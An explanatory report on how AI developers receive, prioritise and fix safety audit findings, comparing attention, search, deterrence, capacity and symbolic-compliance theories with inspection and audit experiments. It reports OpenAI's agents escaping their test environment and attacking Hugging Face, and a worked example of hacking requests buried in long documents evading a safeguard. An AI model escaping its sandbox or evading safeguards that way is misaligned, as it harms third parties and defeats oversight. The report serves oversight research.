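# How safety audit findings shape attention and remediation at AI developers

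## What a safety finding is and how it reaches a fix

A safety finding is a report of a specific problem in an AI system, or in how a company builds and runs one, that has caused or could cause harm. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, get these findings from their own staff, outside testers, government institutes and sometimes people hurt by a failure. They fix some of the problems before the next launch, some much later, and some not at all.

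The danger of a problem does not necessarily determine which of these happens. Two findings that point to equally serious harm can end differently inside the same company if one reaches a manager who has just dealt with something similar and has engineers to spare, while the other arrives during a launch week in an inbox that three teams share. There seems to be no controlled or long-running study of how AI developers handle findings, so most of the systematic evidence on why outcomes differ comes from other hazardous industries.

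### The terms, on one example

Suppose a company plans to release a new model on 30 June. The model should refuse to help anyone break into computer networks, and as a safeguard the company has added a second program that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones. On 20 June an outside evaluator reports that the safeguard missed forbidden requests buried deep in a long document in 18 of 20 attempts. This example illustrates every term below.

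| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party evaluation | Testing of a model, safeguard or practice by a body outside the developer, with or without formal criteria | The evaluator's 20 attempts to get past the safeguard |
| Audit | A structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria or claims, by staff or outsiders who did not do the work under review | A check of whether the safeguard blocks as much as the company's safety policy promises |
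| Finding | A specific safety problem that an audit, evaluation or incident review reports | "Requests deep in long documents get past the safeguard" |
| Incident | An event in which a system causes harm or acts outside its permitted bounds | After release, a criminal uses the trick and breaks into a hospital's network |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused serious harm but did not, by chance or because a safeguard held | The criminal gets the instructions, but the hospital has already closed the hole |
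| Remediation | Work that removes or reduces the problem, as distinct from a promise or a change on paper | Engineers make the safeguard read whole documents |
| Verified fix | A remediation that someone other than the team that made it has retested | The evaluator repeats the attempts on the repaired version |

An auditor works from a written standard, which an evaluator doesn't necessarily need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in its title more strictly: outsiders with deep access to unpublished information verify a developer's claims and judge its practices against standards. According to the paper, this kind of auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025. The table's broader definition of an audit also includes internal audit, a company's own checking function, which reports directly to the board to keep it independent of the managers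 whose work it reviews.

An event can be both an incident and a near miss. If the model gives out the instructions and no break-in follows, the system has acted outside its bounds but serious harm has not happened, so both terms apply. A near miss is an event, while *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The gap in the safeguard is a hazard from the day the company installs the safeguard, but there is no near miss until someone uses the gap.

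### Who produces findings

Developers' own testers and security staff see the most. Formal internal audit plays a smaller part. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance, as opposed to particular technical claims. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release, and developers have fixed problems they found. Non-profit evaluators include METR, which studies what AI systems can do without supervision, and SecureBio, which tests what they know about biology.

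In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will assess its systems from inside the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the four have quite different terms of access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four credible partners but says their access falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September.

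Academic researchers and ordinary users also find flaws, often in settings the developer never thought to test. Victims find them too. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company that November.

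### How this differs from auditing accounts or inspecting a plant

People who test AI models mostly have to devise the test themselves, and the result is a measurement with no agreed pass mark. By contrast, a financial auditor compares a company's books with published accounting rules and gives an opinion in a standard form, and a plant inspector checks whether a machine has its guard. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* said that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what their reports must contain.

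Outside evaluators also depend largely on developers' consent. Developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that use non-public information, as Brundage and colleagues note. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post reporting the results. Unlike a financial auditor, who takes a fee from the client, METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR has acknowledged elsewhere that this gives it a reason to keep relations cordial. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no reward that depends on what they find.

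An AI product may change soon after an audit, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about it can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want every conclusion to carry a validity period. Gomez and colleagues expect checks on a model's behaviour to become outdated fastest, because new ways around safeguards keep appearing, and checks on governance to stay valid longest.

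A safety audit is probably most similar to penetration testing, in which a company invites specialists to break into its own computers. As in an audit, the tester looks for unexpected weaknesses and works with the client to fix them over several rounds.

### From report to retest

The evaluator's finding must go through six stages to become a verified fix. The evaluator reports it, someone with authority notices it, staff work out what it means, managers rank it against other work, engineers fix it, and someone else retests the result. Real cases move back and forth between these stages, and a finding can stall at any of them.

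Outside evaluators can report only the weaknesses they have time to find. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Even with 14 days' notice, an evaluator has to find a weakness within four days to report it ten days before release. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says that independent work often needs at least 20.

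Unlike evaluators under contract, outside researchers often don't know whom to write to about a flaw. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, consulted 49 experts, and found that many researchers did not know of the existing channels. Developers often keep two or three separate addresses for different kinds of report, and the forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Some people give up and post the flaw on social media.

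A finding counts as noticed only when it reaches someone who can delay the launch or assign engineers. If a contact person forwards the evaluator's email and hears nothing back, the finding has not yet been noticed. Noticing is the stage most relevant to the attention-based view, a theory of the firm in which a company's actions depend on which issues its decision-makers attend to. California's complaint alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their test environment. Missing the signs would be a failure to notice, whereas ignoring them would be a failure at a later stage, after OpenAI had noticed them. The allegation is untested and doesn't specify which happened.

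Suppose the head of safety reads the report on 21 June. Her engineers must decide what it describes. The 18 successes may reveal a general gap or a quirk of one wording. They may also come from an older version of the model. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported outside tests on early checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, and the final version may behave better. Missing details make such doubts hard to resolve. Developers need to know the model, its version, the product through which the user reached it and the user's location, but most of the forms that Longpre and colleagues examined ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI under human control, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about behaviour outside its specific setting. That is a fair reason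 to discount a finding, but with a launch ten days away, the engineers also have an incentive to do so.

The company then decides how to rank the finding against its other priorities. It could postpone the release, go ahead while watching accounts for abuse, or go ahead and repair the safeguard in July. The drawbacks of delay are obvious to everyone involved, while the harm is only possible. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can keep its date. Outside evaluators face the same problem even when they work inside the company; Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a repair postponed to July would soon compete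 with preparations for the next model.

When engineers do start, they can block the specific failure or repair the underlying weakness. Blocking the evaluator's 20 prompts takes an afternoon. Making the safeguard read entire documents takes longer, slows the product and may block harmless requests. If the fault is in the trained model itself, removing it can require retraining, which is expensive.

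The retest is easy to skip, because by then the company regards the matter as closed. The evaluator's access may have ended, or the version on sale may differ from the one the evaluator saw. OpenAI said it had dealt with a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that AISI had found, but AISI could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a procedure that would make a skipped retest visible. Its audits would test whether a developer's staff understand the work that AI has done for them. Each adverse result would get a named owner and a deadline. When the owner reported that the repair was complete, auditors would check it, and restrictions would stay in force until they changed its status to "Remediation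 Verified".

### Timing, severity and relatedness

Three properties of a finding might affect how far it gets, and each of them hides a distinction that matters for reading the evidence.

Timing covers both a finding's position, which is when it arrives relative to a release decision and to earlier findings, and its recency, which is how long ago it arrived. The evaluator's report has a fixed position, ten days before release, but its recency changes daily. On 11 July it is 21 days old, and the model has been on sale for 11 days. Suppose a user reports a different weakness on 10 July and the company fixes that one first. The newer report may have drawn more attention, or the company may care more about flaws in a product the public already uses. Arrival dates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

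The timing of a finding can also be measured against decisions other than public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. For a risk of that kind, a finding made ten days before release may be months late.

Severity is how bad the actual or plausible harm is. The label on a finding ("high", "critical") is someone's estimate of severity, and people may disagree about what to estimate. Academics consulted by Longpre and colleagues wanted to separate harm to individuals from harm to society, since a flaw can be severe for one and minor for the other. If a team tends to write "high" on problems it already intends to fix, high-severity findings will appear in its records as quickly fixed, even if the actual danger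 didn't affect the order of work.

Relatedness is how far a finding shares a cause, system or type with earlier findings, at the same firm or another. In the example, the safeguard misses buried hacking requests because it reads only the opening pages of a document. In a second report, requests about dangerous viruses get through for the same reason, so one repair fixes both problems. A third report also concerns hacking, but this time an administrator has switched the safeguard off for one group of customers. A company that files reports by topic will group this third finding with the evaluator's, although the two need separate repairs.

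Some flaws also affect many companies' models at once. Those who receive a report don't pass it on by default, so whoever found the flaw has to notify each developer separately. A repeat finding is one that already came up in an earlier audit, evaluation or incident. It may recur because nobody acted on it, because the fix was superficial, or because a later update undid the fix.

### The missing numbers

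Measuring how well a company handles findings requires a complete list of them, the date each one passed each stage, and a record of which are still open. AI developers publish few findings, fewer dates, and almost no lists of open findings. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues judged public reporting on outside assessments sparse and inconsistent, and some of the reports that companies issue with new models did not name the evaluators.

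Outsiders do not know the total either. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports California's claim that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. Even unusually open exercises leave gaps. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and none of them had a right to approve the public report. But each received a private report first, could redact non-public information about itself, and could have withdrawn silently before approving any of it for publication. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

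The publicly known cases are likely to be a skewed sample, because a company has good reason to announce a finding together with its repair and little reason to announce one it has left alone. Suppose a developer receives ten findings, fixes five within ten days and leaves the other five open for a year. If only the fixed ones are published, readers will see that every reported finding was fixed within ten days, but not that half of all findings were left open. Statistical methods can account for open cases, but they require a count of those cases, and no such count is public for AI developers.

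## Theories of organisational attention and what they predict

Without a full count of findings, outsiders can't measure how AI developers choose among them. They can still work out which patterns to look for, because researchers have been studying how organisations respond to problems since the 1940s. Much of that work starts from Herbert Simon's point that people can attend to only a few things at once. *Attention and organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, explains that the tradition Simon founded sees an organisation as partly a response to that limit, since its hierarchy and division of tasks direct each person's attention to a small part of the whole.

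### The attention-based view

Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argues that what a firm does results from how it channels and distributes its decision-makers' attention. He defines attention broadly to include noticing, categorising and interpreting something, and spending time and effort on it. People attend both to issues, such as problems and threats, and to answers, the actions they could take. A safety manager can therefore worry about an audit finding for weeks without having any repair in mind.

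One of the theory's three principles, which Ocasio calls focus of attention, is that decision-makers consider only a few issues and answers at a time, and that what they do depends on which ones they consider. Routine tasks are a partial exception, because people can do them with little thought, as an experienced driver changes gear. A company that receives a hundred similar reports a week may process them with as little thought. That saves effort, but a new kind of failure that resembles an old one will get the old response. Ocasio also points out that people act faster and more accurately on whatever they concentrate on.

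Situated attention means that what people attend to depends more on their situation than on their character. Ocasio's main evidence is a set of field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his collaborators. People in parks and parking garages littered less where the ground was clean, and less still where there was a single piece of litter. Littering also fell when someone working for the experimenters dropped litter in a clean place, though it would have risen if people had copied what they saw. Ocasio argues that the violation drew their attention to the norm against littering. By analogy, one conspicuous safety failure might prompt more care than the twentieth in a row, but the experiments tested individuals making a trivial choice, so they are weak support for a claim about firms.

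According to the principle of structural distribution of attention, a firm's rules, resources and relationships determine which people encounter which issues, and where. Ocasio cites Joseph Bower's 1970 study of investment decisions in a large American company, which found that managers at each level of the process defined the situation differently. In an AI company, the safety team could see an audit finding as a research result, while the product team sees the same finding as a threat to the schedule and the board sees it as a legal risk.

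### How channels decide who hears a finding

Firms bring issues to decision-makers through what Ocasio calls procedural and communication channels, meaning meetings, reports and administrative procedures. Each has a location, a timetable and rules. A committee that meets in a factory will think of production problems more readily than one that meets at headquarters. A committee's agenda also determines which problems it discusses and for how long.

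Small differences in a channel can therefore have large effects. Suppose the model in the earlier example, whose safeguard misses hacking requests buried in long documents, is due for release on 30 June. The committee that approves releases meets on 22 and 29 June and closes its agenda two days before each meeting. If the evaluator reports the flaw on 20 June, the committee hears about it on 22 June, eight days before the release. If the evaluator reports the same flaw a day later, the committee hears about it on 29 June, the day before the release.

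People who never attend the meeting can also influence it. Ocasio distinguishes decision-makers, who take part in a channel, from players, who have the power to steer it. A chief executive may affect the decisions of the board committee that sets executive pay without sitting on it. Similarly, a chief executive who has promised investors a launch date influences the release committee without attending its meetings. Existing resources matter too, because managers tend to prefer answers that the firm already knows how to carry out. A developer with a strong team for filtering requests may treat a finding as a filtering problem even when the fault is in the model.

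Findings also get lost between channels. Ocasio and Joseph (2005), in *An Attention-Based Theory of Strategy Formulation*, describe strategy as the product of networks of operational and governance channels, some tightly connected and some loosely. At an AI developer, the engineers' list of open faults is an operational channel and the release committee is a governance channel. If the two are only loosely connected, a fault can stay on the list for months without the committee learning of it. Ocasio also treats adopting a plan as only one step, with many more needed to carry it out, so a committee can order a repair that nobody makes.

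### From noticing to sustained engagement

Difficult repairs usually need to be discussed more than once. In *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues (2024) describe a shift from treating attention as something in one manager's head to treating it as engagement that people sustain together over time. They note that the original theory did not consider how the structures that direct attention change.

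One article they introduce, by Kudesia and Lang, draws on 80 qualitative case studies of 42 crises and distinguishes three qualities of attention. Stability is sustained focus, vividness is a rich understanding of events, and coherence is agreement among the people involved about what they are attending to. For the safeguard, stability would mean that someone is still working on it in September. Vividness would mean that managers know how the requests got through, not just that the finding was rated "high". Coherence would mean that the safety and product teams agree on what counts as fixed.

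Some quantitative evidence suggests that sustained engagement matters. Mack, Cho and Yi, whose article Joseph and colleagues also summarise, studied American banks from 2002 to 2010 using transcripts of investor calls and loan records. Banks whose top managers were both focused and consistent in their attention responded better to the housing crisis, reducing their exposure to property loans. But the researchers could not assign attention at random, and well-run banks might have had both attentive managers and prudent loans without one causing the other.

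Joseph and colleagues also argue that an organisation's total attention is not fixed. Each person can attend to only so much at once, but a firm can spread issues across people and channels, and can rebuild channels that stop working. At the telecommunications company Ericsson, staff revived or reinvented channels that a restructuring had disrupted. A developer that reorganises its safety team might likewise lose the channel that carried findings to managers until employees build another.

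### Goals as thresholds

Richard Cyert and James March argued in 1963 that firms treat goals as thresholds to reach, rather than trying to do as well as possible on each. *Structuring the situation* (Greve, 2023) sets out and assesses their theory. Managers compare a measured result with an aspiration level, the lowest result they consider good enough. A result above that level needs no action, but one below it starts problemistic search, in which managers look for a solution and stop at the first option that seems good enough.

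Managers set aspiration levels by looking at their firm's past results and those of similar firms. This can make a poor result look acceptable. If a developer's last three models let through 6 percent of forbidden requests and its competitors' models let through 7 percent, a new model that lets through 6 percent will look satisfactory, however dangerous those requests are.

Firms first search for solutions close to the symptom and to what they already do. They search more widely only if they find nothing good enough nearby. For the safeguard, the nearest solution is to block the evaluator's 20 prompts. If the next test uses the same prompts, the score recovers and the firm stops searching, even though the weakness remains.

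Cyert and March also argued that firms often deal with conflicting goals one after another instead of weighing them together. For example, a developer might work on a launch in June and leave a safeguard until July. Nobody has to decide that the launch date matters more than the risk, because the two are never on the same agenda. The conflict returns if another launch is scheduled for July.

The evidence for this theory is stronger on whether firms change than on where they search. Greve counts well over 200 studies that test whether falling below an aspiration level leads firms to change, though most concern profits. He calls the evidence on where firms search "remarkably limited". Firms do tend to search nearby, but they may do so because it is often the most efficient way to search. He also cites research in which severe shortfalls led people to search further afield immediately.

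When a firm turns a broad goal into a number, decision-makers tend to focus on the number and neglect the goal. Greve reports that when several measures are available, managers can choose the most flattering one and do nothing. For example, a developer could respond to an audit finding of 18 failures in 20 attempts by pointing to a 99 percent success rate on ordinary requests.

### Cost, capacity and appearance

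Deterrence theory, which holds that firms fix what is costly to leave alone, is another explanation that can account for slow or missing repairs without any lapse of attention. Suppose a repair would cost $2 million, including the cost of delay, and leaving the problem carries a 5 percent chance of a $30 million penalty. The expected penalty is $1.5 million, so a company that cares only about its own costs leaves the problem. If inspectors double the chance of detection, the expected penalty rises to $3 million and the company makes the repair. The managers fully understand the problem in both cases. Lawsuits and lost customers deter in the same way as fines. The theory is harder to apply to new kinds of harm, because managers have little basis for estimating the chance or size of a penalty.

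Limited capacity is the simplest explanation, since firms can fix only what their people, money and knowledge allow. If a developer receives 12 findings a month and its engineers can repair 10, it will have 24 open findings after a year even if every manager reads every report. Some faults also have no known repair. Greve adds that organisations usually have high workloads, so stopping to search for a solution can badly delay both the search and the regular work. An overloaded company may therefore look indifferent to outsiders.

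Symbolic compliance is a formal response that satisfies the auditor and leaves practice unchanged. Under this explanation, firms fix what someone checks, which can happen without bad faith. Auditors ask for written policies because they are easier to inspect than daily practice, and companies supply them. Some formal responses do lead to real change later, for example when a newly appointed safety officer starts to use the job's formal powers, so it is risky to judge a response as symbolic when it first appears.

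These explanations can all be true of the same company. A penalty can make managers attend to a finding, and their attention can lead them to hire engineers. The theories differ on which of these factors is the bottleneck.

### What each theory predicts

The table lists the theories' predictions for the three properties of a finding. Most of these predictions are inferences from the general theories, which were not devised with AI developers in mind. A dagger marks the predictions that would best distinguish between the theories.

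| Theory | Timing | Severity | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based view | A fix becomes less likely as newer issues displace the finding, and a simple reminder makes it more likely again † | Severity matters most when it changes who hears the finding | A recent similar finding helps if the same people hear both, and helps little if they travel through separate channels |
| Problemistic search | Work starts when a measure misses its target and stops when the measure recovers | Effort jumps at the target, so a narrow miss starts a search and a narrow pass does not † | Early repairs stay close to the symptom, so findings with the same cause recur until the firm searches more widely |
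| Deterrence | Fixes cluster before deadlines and expected checks, and the age of a finding has no effect of its own | Severity matters only as far as the firm expects to pay for the harm † | Repeat findings get faster fixes if the penalty rises with repetition |
| Limited capacity | Fixes slow down when a launch or a backlog occupies the engineers, and extra engineers speed them up † | Among equally severe findings, the easy ones close first | Findings that share a cause close together, because one repair serves them all |
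| Symbolic compliance | A formal response arrives before the check, and practice slips back afterwards † | The severity label affects how elaborate the response is, with little effect on the danger | The case that the auditor tested closes, while similar cases stay open |

Slow repairs during a launch week are consistent with several rows of the table. Managers and engineers are both busy, and the company may be pursuing its launch goal first. A reminder is a better test of attention. If a colleague puts an old finding back on the agenda without adding new information, staff or money, and engineers then repair it within days, capacity was probably not the obstacle. A reminder from a regulator would be harder to interpret, because the company might take it as a warning that a penalty is coming. Inspections are hard to interpret for the same reason, since they both direct attention and threaten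 punishment.

Retesting with prompts that were not in the original report would show whether a repair was superficial, but not why, because both problemistic search and symbolic compliance lead to a repair that covers only the tested case. The difference should appear after the repair fails the new test. A company looking for a solution will search more widely, while one that only wants to satisfy the auditor will block the new prompts too.

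Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve found that less profitable airlines changed their fleets more after an accident than highly profitable ones did, according to INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*. Replacing aircraft is expensive, so if money were the main limit, the more profitable airlines should have replaced more of their fleets. The researchers' explanation is that the less profitable airlines were more worried about survival and sold models that people perceived as less safe.

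That is evidence against a simple version of the capacity theory, in which richer firms fix more. It is less helpful in choosing among the other theories. An airline that fears collapse may attend more closely to safety, or it may calculate that it could not survive losing customers after another accident, in which case the deterrent is the market. Selling an aircraft model that passengers distrust could also be partly symbolic.

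### How much a decline in attention could matter

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the timing prediction matters. Suppose a developer receives 100 findings on the same day. Each has a 40 percent chance of being closed in the first month. As attention fades, the monthly chance for any finding still open falls smoothly, halving every three months. In month *m* it is

chance of closing = 0.40 × (1/2)^((*m* − 1)/3).

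This gives 40 percent in month 1, about 32 percent in month 2, 25 percent in month 3 and 20 percent in month 4. The share still open is the product of each month's chance of not closing. That is 0.60 × 0.68, or about 41 percent, after two months, and 0.60 × 0.68 × 0.75, or about 31 percent, after three. The table continues the calculation and compares it with a constant 40 percent monthly chance of closing. Its last column shows a different model, explained below.

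| End of month | Chance of closing that month, with decay | Still open, with decay | Still open, constant 40 percent | Still open, no decay but mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 32% | 41% | 36% | 38% |
| 3 | 25% | 31% | 22% | 27% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 13% | 21% |
| 7 | 10% | 16% | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 5% | 13% | 0.6% | 12% |
| 12 | 3% | 12% | 0.2% | 12% |

If attention decays, about 12 of the 100 findings are still open after a year. With a constant chance of closing each month, the share still open would be 0.6 to the power of 12, or about 0.2 percent, so probably none would be. The first month is the same in both cases, so a company that reports only how many findings it closes within 30 days would look equally good either way. Waiting beyond a year hardly helps if attention decays, because the chance of closing shrinks so fast that about 11 of the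 100 findings never close.

The result depends on how the chance declines. If it stayed at 40 percent for three months, dropped to 20 percent for the next three, and kept halving every three months, about 7 percent of findings would remain open after a year instead of 12.

The model also treats all findings as equally severe and independent, although a single repair may close several. It omits new findings, launches that interrupt the work, and reminders. It counts a finding as closed whether or not anyone has retested the repair.

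The most important omission is difficulty, because differences in difficulty can produce almost the same figures without any loss of attention. Suppose that each month, 85 of the 100 findings have a constant 47 percent chance of closing because they are easy, and the other 15 have a constant 2 percent chance because they are hard. About 40 percent again close in the first month and about 12 percent remain open after a year, as the last column shows. The rate of closure falls because the easy findings close first, leaving the hard ones. Between those points, the two models never differ by more than about four or five findings in 100, which would be difficult to detect in a small set of records. A falling rate of closure is therefore not enough to show that attention has decayed. Researchers would also need to know how hard each finding was to fix. The same caution applies to the evidence for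 decay after serious errors in other industries.

### Can attention explain anything in advance?

The main objection to attention as an explanation is that it fits any outcome. Whether or not a company repairs a fault, the result can be attributed to what its managers attended to. Ocasio counts it as an advantage that his theory can account for successful adaptation, inappropriate change and a failure to change at all, but this flexibility makes the theory less useful for predicting what a company will fix. He acknowledges that the theory was at a "relatively primitive state" of development and that its mechanisms were very general.

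His definition makes the problem worse because it includes spending time and effort. Measuring attention by the hours that engineers spent on a repair would show that attention leads to repairs, but that finding would be close to true by definition.

The same weakness can appear in studies that use good data. Dawn (2015) reports research by Peter Madsen on all large American commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most frequent when airlines were hitting their profit targets, and less frequent when profits were well above or below target. Madsen suggests that managers close to a target may pay less attention to safety without realising it. But the study, as Dawn describes it, used records of accidents and profits, which do not measure managers' attention. Managers who knowingly cut safety spending to reach the target would produce the same pattern.

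The objection is a good reason to reject attention as an explanation for a single case when the outcome is the only evidence of attention. It is much weaker if researchers measure attention separately, before they know what the company did, which they can do in several ways.

The most common way to measure executives' attention is to analyse what they write and say. Abrahamson and Hambrick (1997), in *Attentional Homogeneity in Industries*, used computer analysis of letters to shareholders in 14 industries. They predicted and found that executives' attention varied more between companies in industries that gave managers more freedom. Other researchers have counted words, coded passages by hand or used software to find recurring topics, and Joseph and colleagues expect large language models to improve on these methods by capturing more of the meaning. All these methods are limited because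 executives choose their words for an audience. An AI company may write at length about safety because its critics are reading, so its public documents could be evidence of symbolic compliance as easily as of attention.

Experiments can measure more directly what people think about. Laureiro-Martinez, Arrieta and Brusoni (2023), in *Microfoundations of Problem Solving*, had managers think aloud as they solved problems, to study how they deliberated as well as what they decided. Their three studies include causal evidence that how people deliberate affects how they solve problems. But the participants worked individually on problems they were given, so the studies don't cover how a problem gets onto a committee's agenda.

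The best measures of attention inside an AI developer would probably come from ordinary records. Researchers could note when someone with authority first opened a report, how many minutes people spent discussing it in a meeting, and how often it returned to the agenda. They would have to exclude repair work from these measures, and record each finding's severity and difficulty before the outcome was known. Even then, managers may give more time to findings they already expect to fix. To get around this, researchers could look for pairs of similar findings that arrived a day apart, where one missed the deadline for a meeting's agenda. The difference in attention within such a pair is close to accidental. Comparing many pairs, in months without a launch, would show whether discussing a finding earlier makes it more likely to be fixed.

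## Experiments on inspections, auditors and near misses

Other hazardous industries already offer randomized comparisons. Regulators have chosen workplaces to inspect by lottery, and researchers have randomly varied who audited a factory or what people knew about earlier near misses.

The effect of an inspection is hard to measure unless inspectors choose workplaces at random. Many inspections follow an accident or a complaint, and injury rates usually fall after a bad spell whether or not anyone inspects, so a fall after a visit is only weak evidence that the inspection helped.

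### Inspections chosen by lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 workplaces that the agency had not selected. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees. The researchers matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in number of employees if several were available. They counted injuries from workers' compensation records instead of firms' own safety logs because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make injuries appear to rise.

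Injuries at inspected firms fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of compensation claims fell by 26 percent, Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee. The decline appears to have lasted at least five years, the longest period the team examined. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed the firms. By 2006, 4.4 percent of inspected firms had not survived, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no detectable change in employment or sales, but the 95 percent confidence interval for sales runs from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent, so a substantial loss remains possible.

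The study provides weaker evidence than a clinical trial, although Levine compares it to one. The agency chose firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it chose from and had to construct the comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor, in its review, classes the study as non-experimental and rates the causal evidence "moderate". It adds that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more credible.

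A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), used random selection by the federal safety agency, OSHA, to measure the effects of inspections. OSHA sent its local offices lists of workplaces with high injury rates. If an office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could manage, and software picked that many at random.

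The team's main prespecified result was weaker than California's. Across 13,251 workplaces, selection for inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3 percent over that year and the next three, according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the study. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 7 percent of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

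The published paper gives a larger figure of 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 fewer per inspection. That is the effect of an inspection, while the 3 percent is the effect of being selected for one, and many workplaces that weren't selected were inspected later anyway. Johnson and colleagues show in their appendix that by the fourth year after the draw, inspectors had visited 78 percent of the selected workplaces and 28 percent of the rest. The gap averaged about 50 percentage points over the whole period, so a 3 percent effect of selection implies an effect of roughly 6 percent per inspection. The longer period and the choice of statistical model may account for the remaining difference.

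Both studies measured injuries, not whether firms fixed the violations inspectors found. According to Levine, an inspection could improve compliance by leading the firm to fix the cited problem, learn from the inspector, or become more aware of safety in general. Only the first necessarily remedies a finding, while general awareness could produce spillovers, or improvements in areas the finding did not mention. The federal agency often reduced a fine if the firm fixed the violation immediately, so a quick repair could be a response to the fine as much as to the visit.

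The five-year effect in California is consistent with the idea that attention fades, because a guard bolted to a machine continues to protect workers even if managers forget the inspection. Repairs to an AI system may be less durable, because a later update can undo them.

The evidence on severity is indirect. In California the cost of injuries fell much more than their number, and at face value the two estimates imply that the average cost per injury fell by about 18 percent. Firms may have dealt with their most dangerous problems first, although a few very expensive claims can also change the total. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to about twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect, and that picking those with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The same percentage reduction prevents more injuries where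 more would otherwise occur, so this doesn't mean that managers at dangerous sites took findings more seriously.

### Auditors whom the factory does not choose or pay

Many auditors, unlike government inspectors, depend for their income on the firms they check. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effect of ending that dependence. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, with pollution readings from three visits. Under the usual system, the factory chose and paid its auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, which suggests that many auditors did not take all the readings they reported.

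The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system with four parts:

- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
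- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for fine particles in smoke, but when the engineers repeated the measurements, they found 59 percent of plants above it. False readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little notice. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

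| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the usual system falsely showed compliance, and the new system reduced that share by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors.

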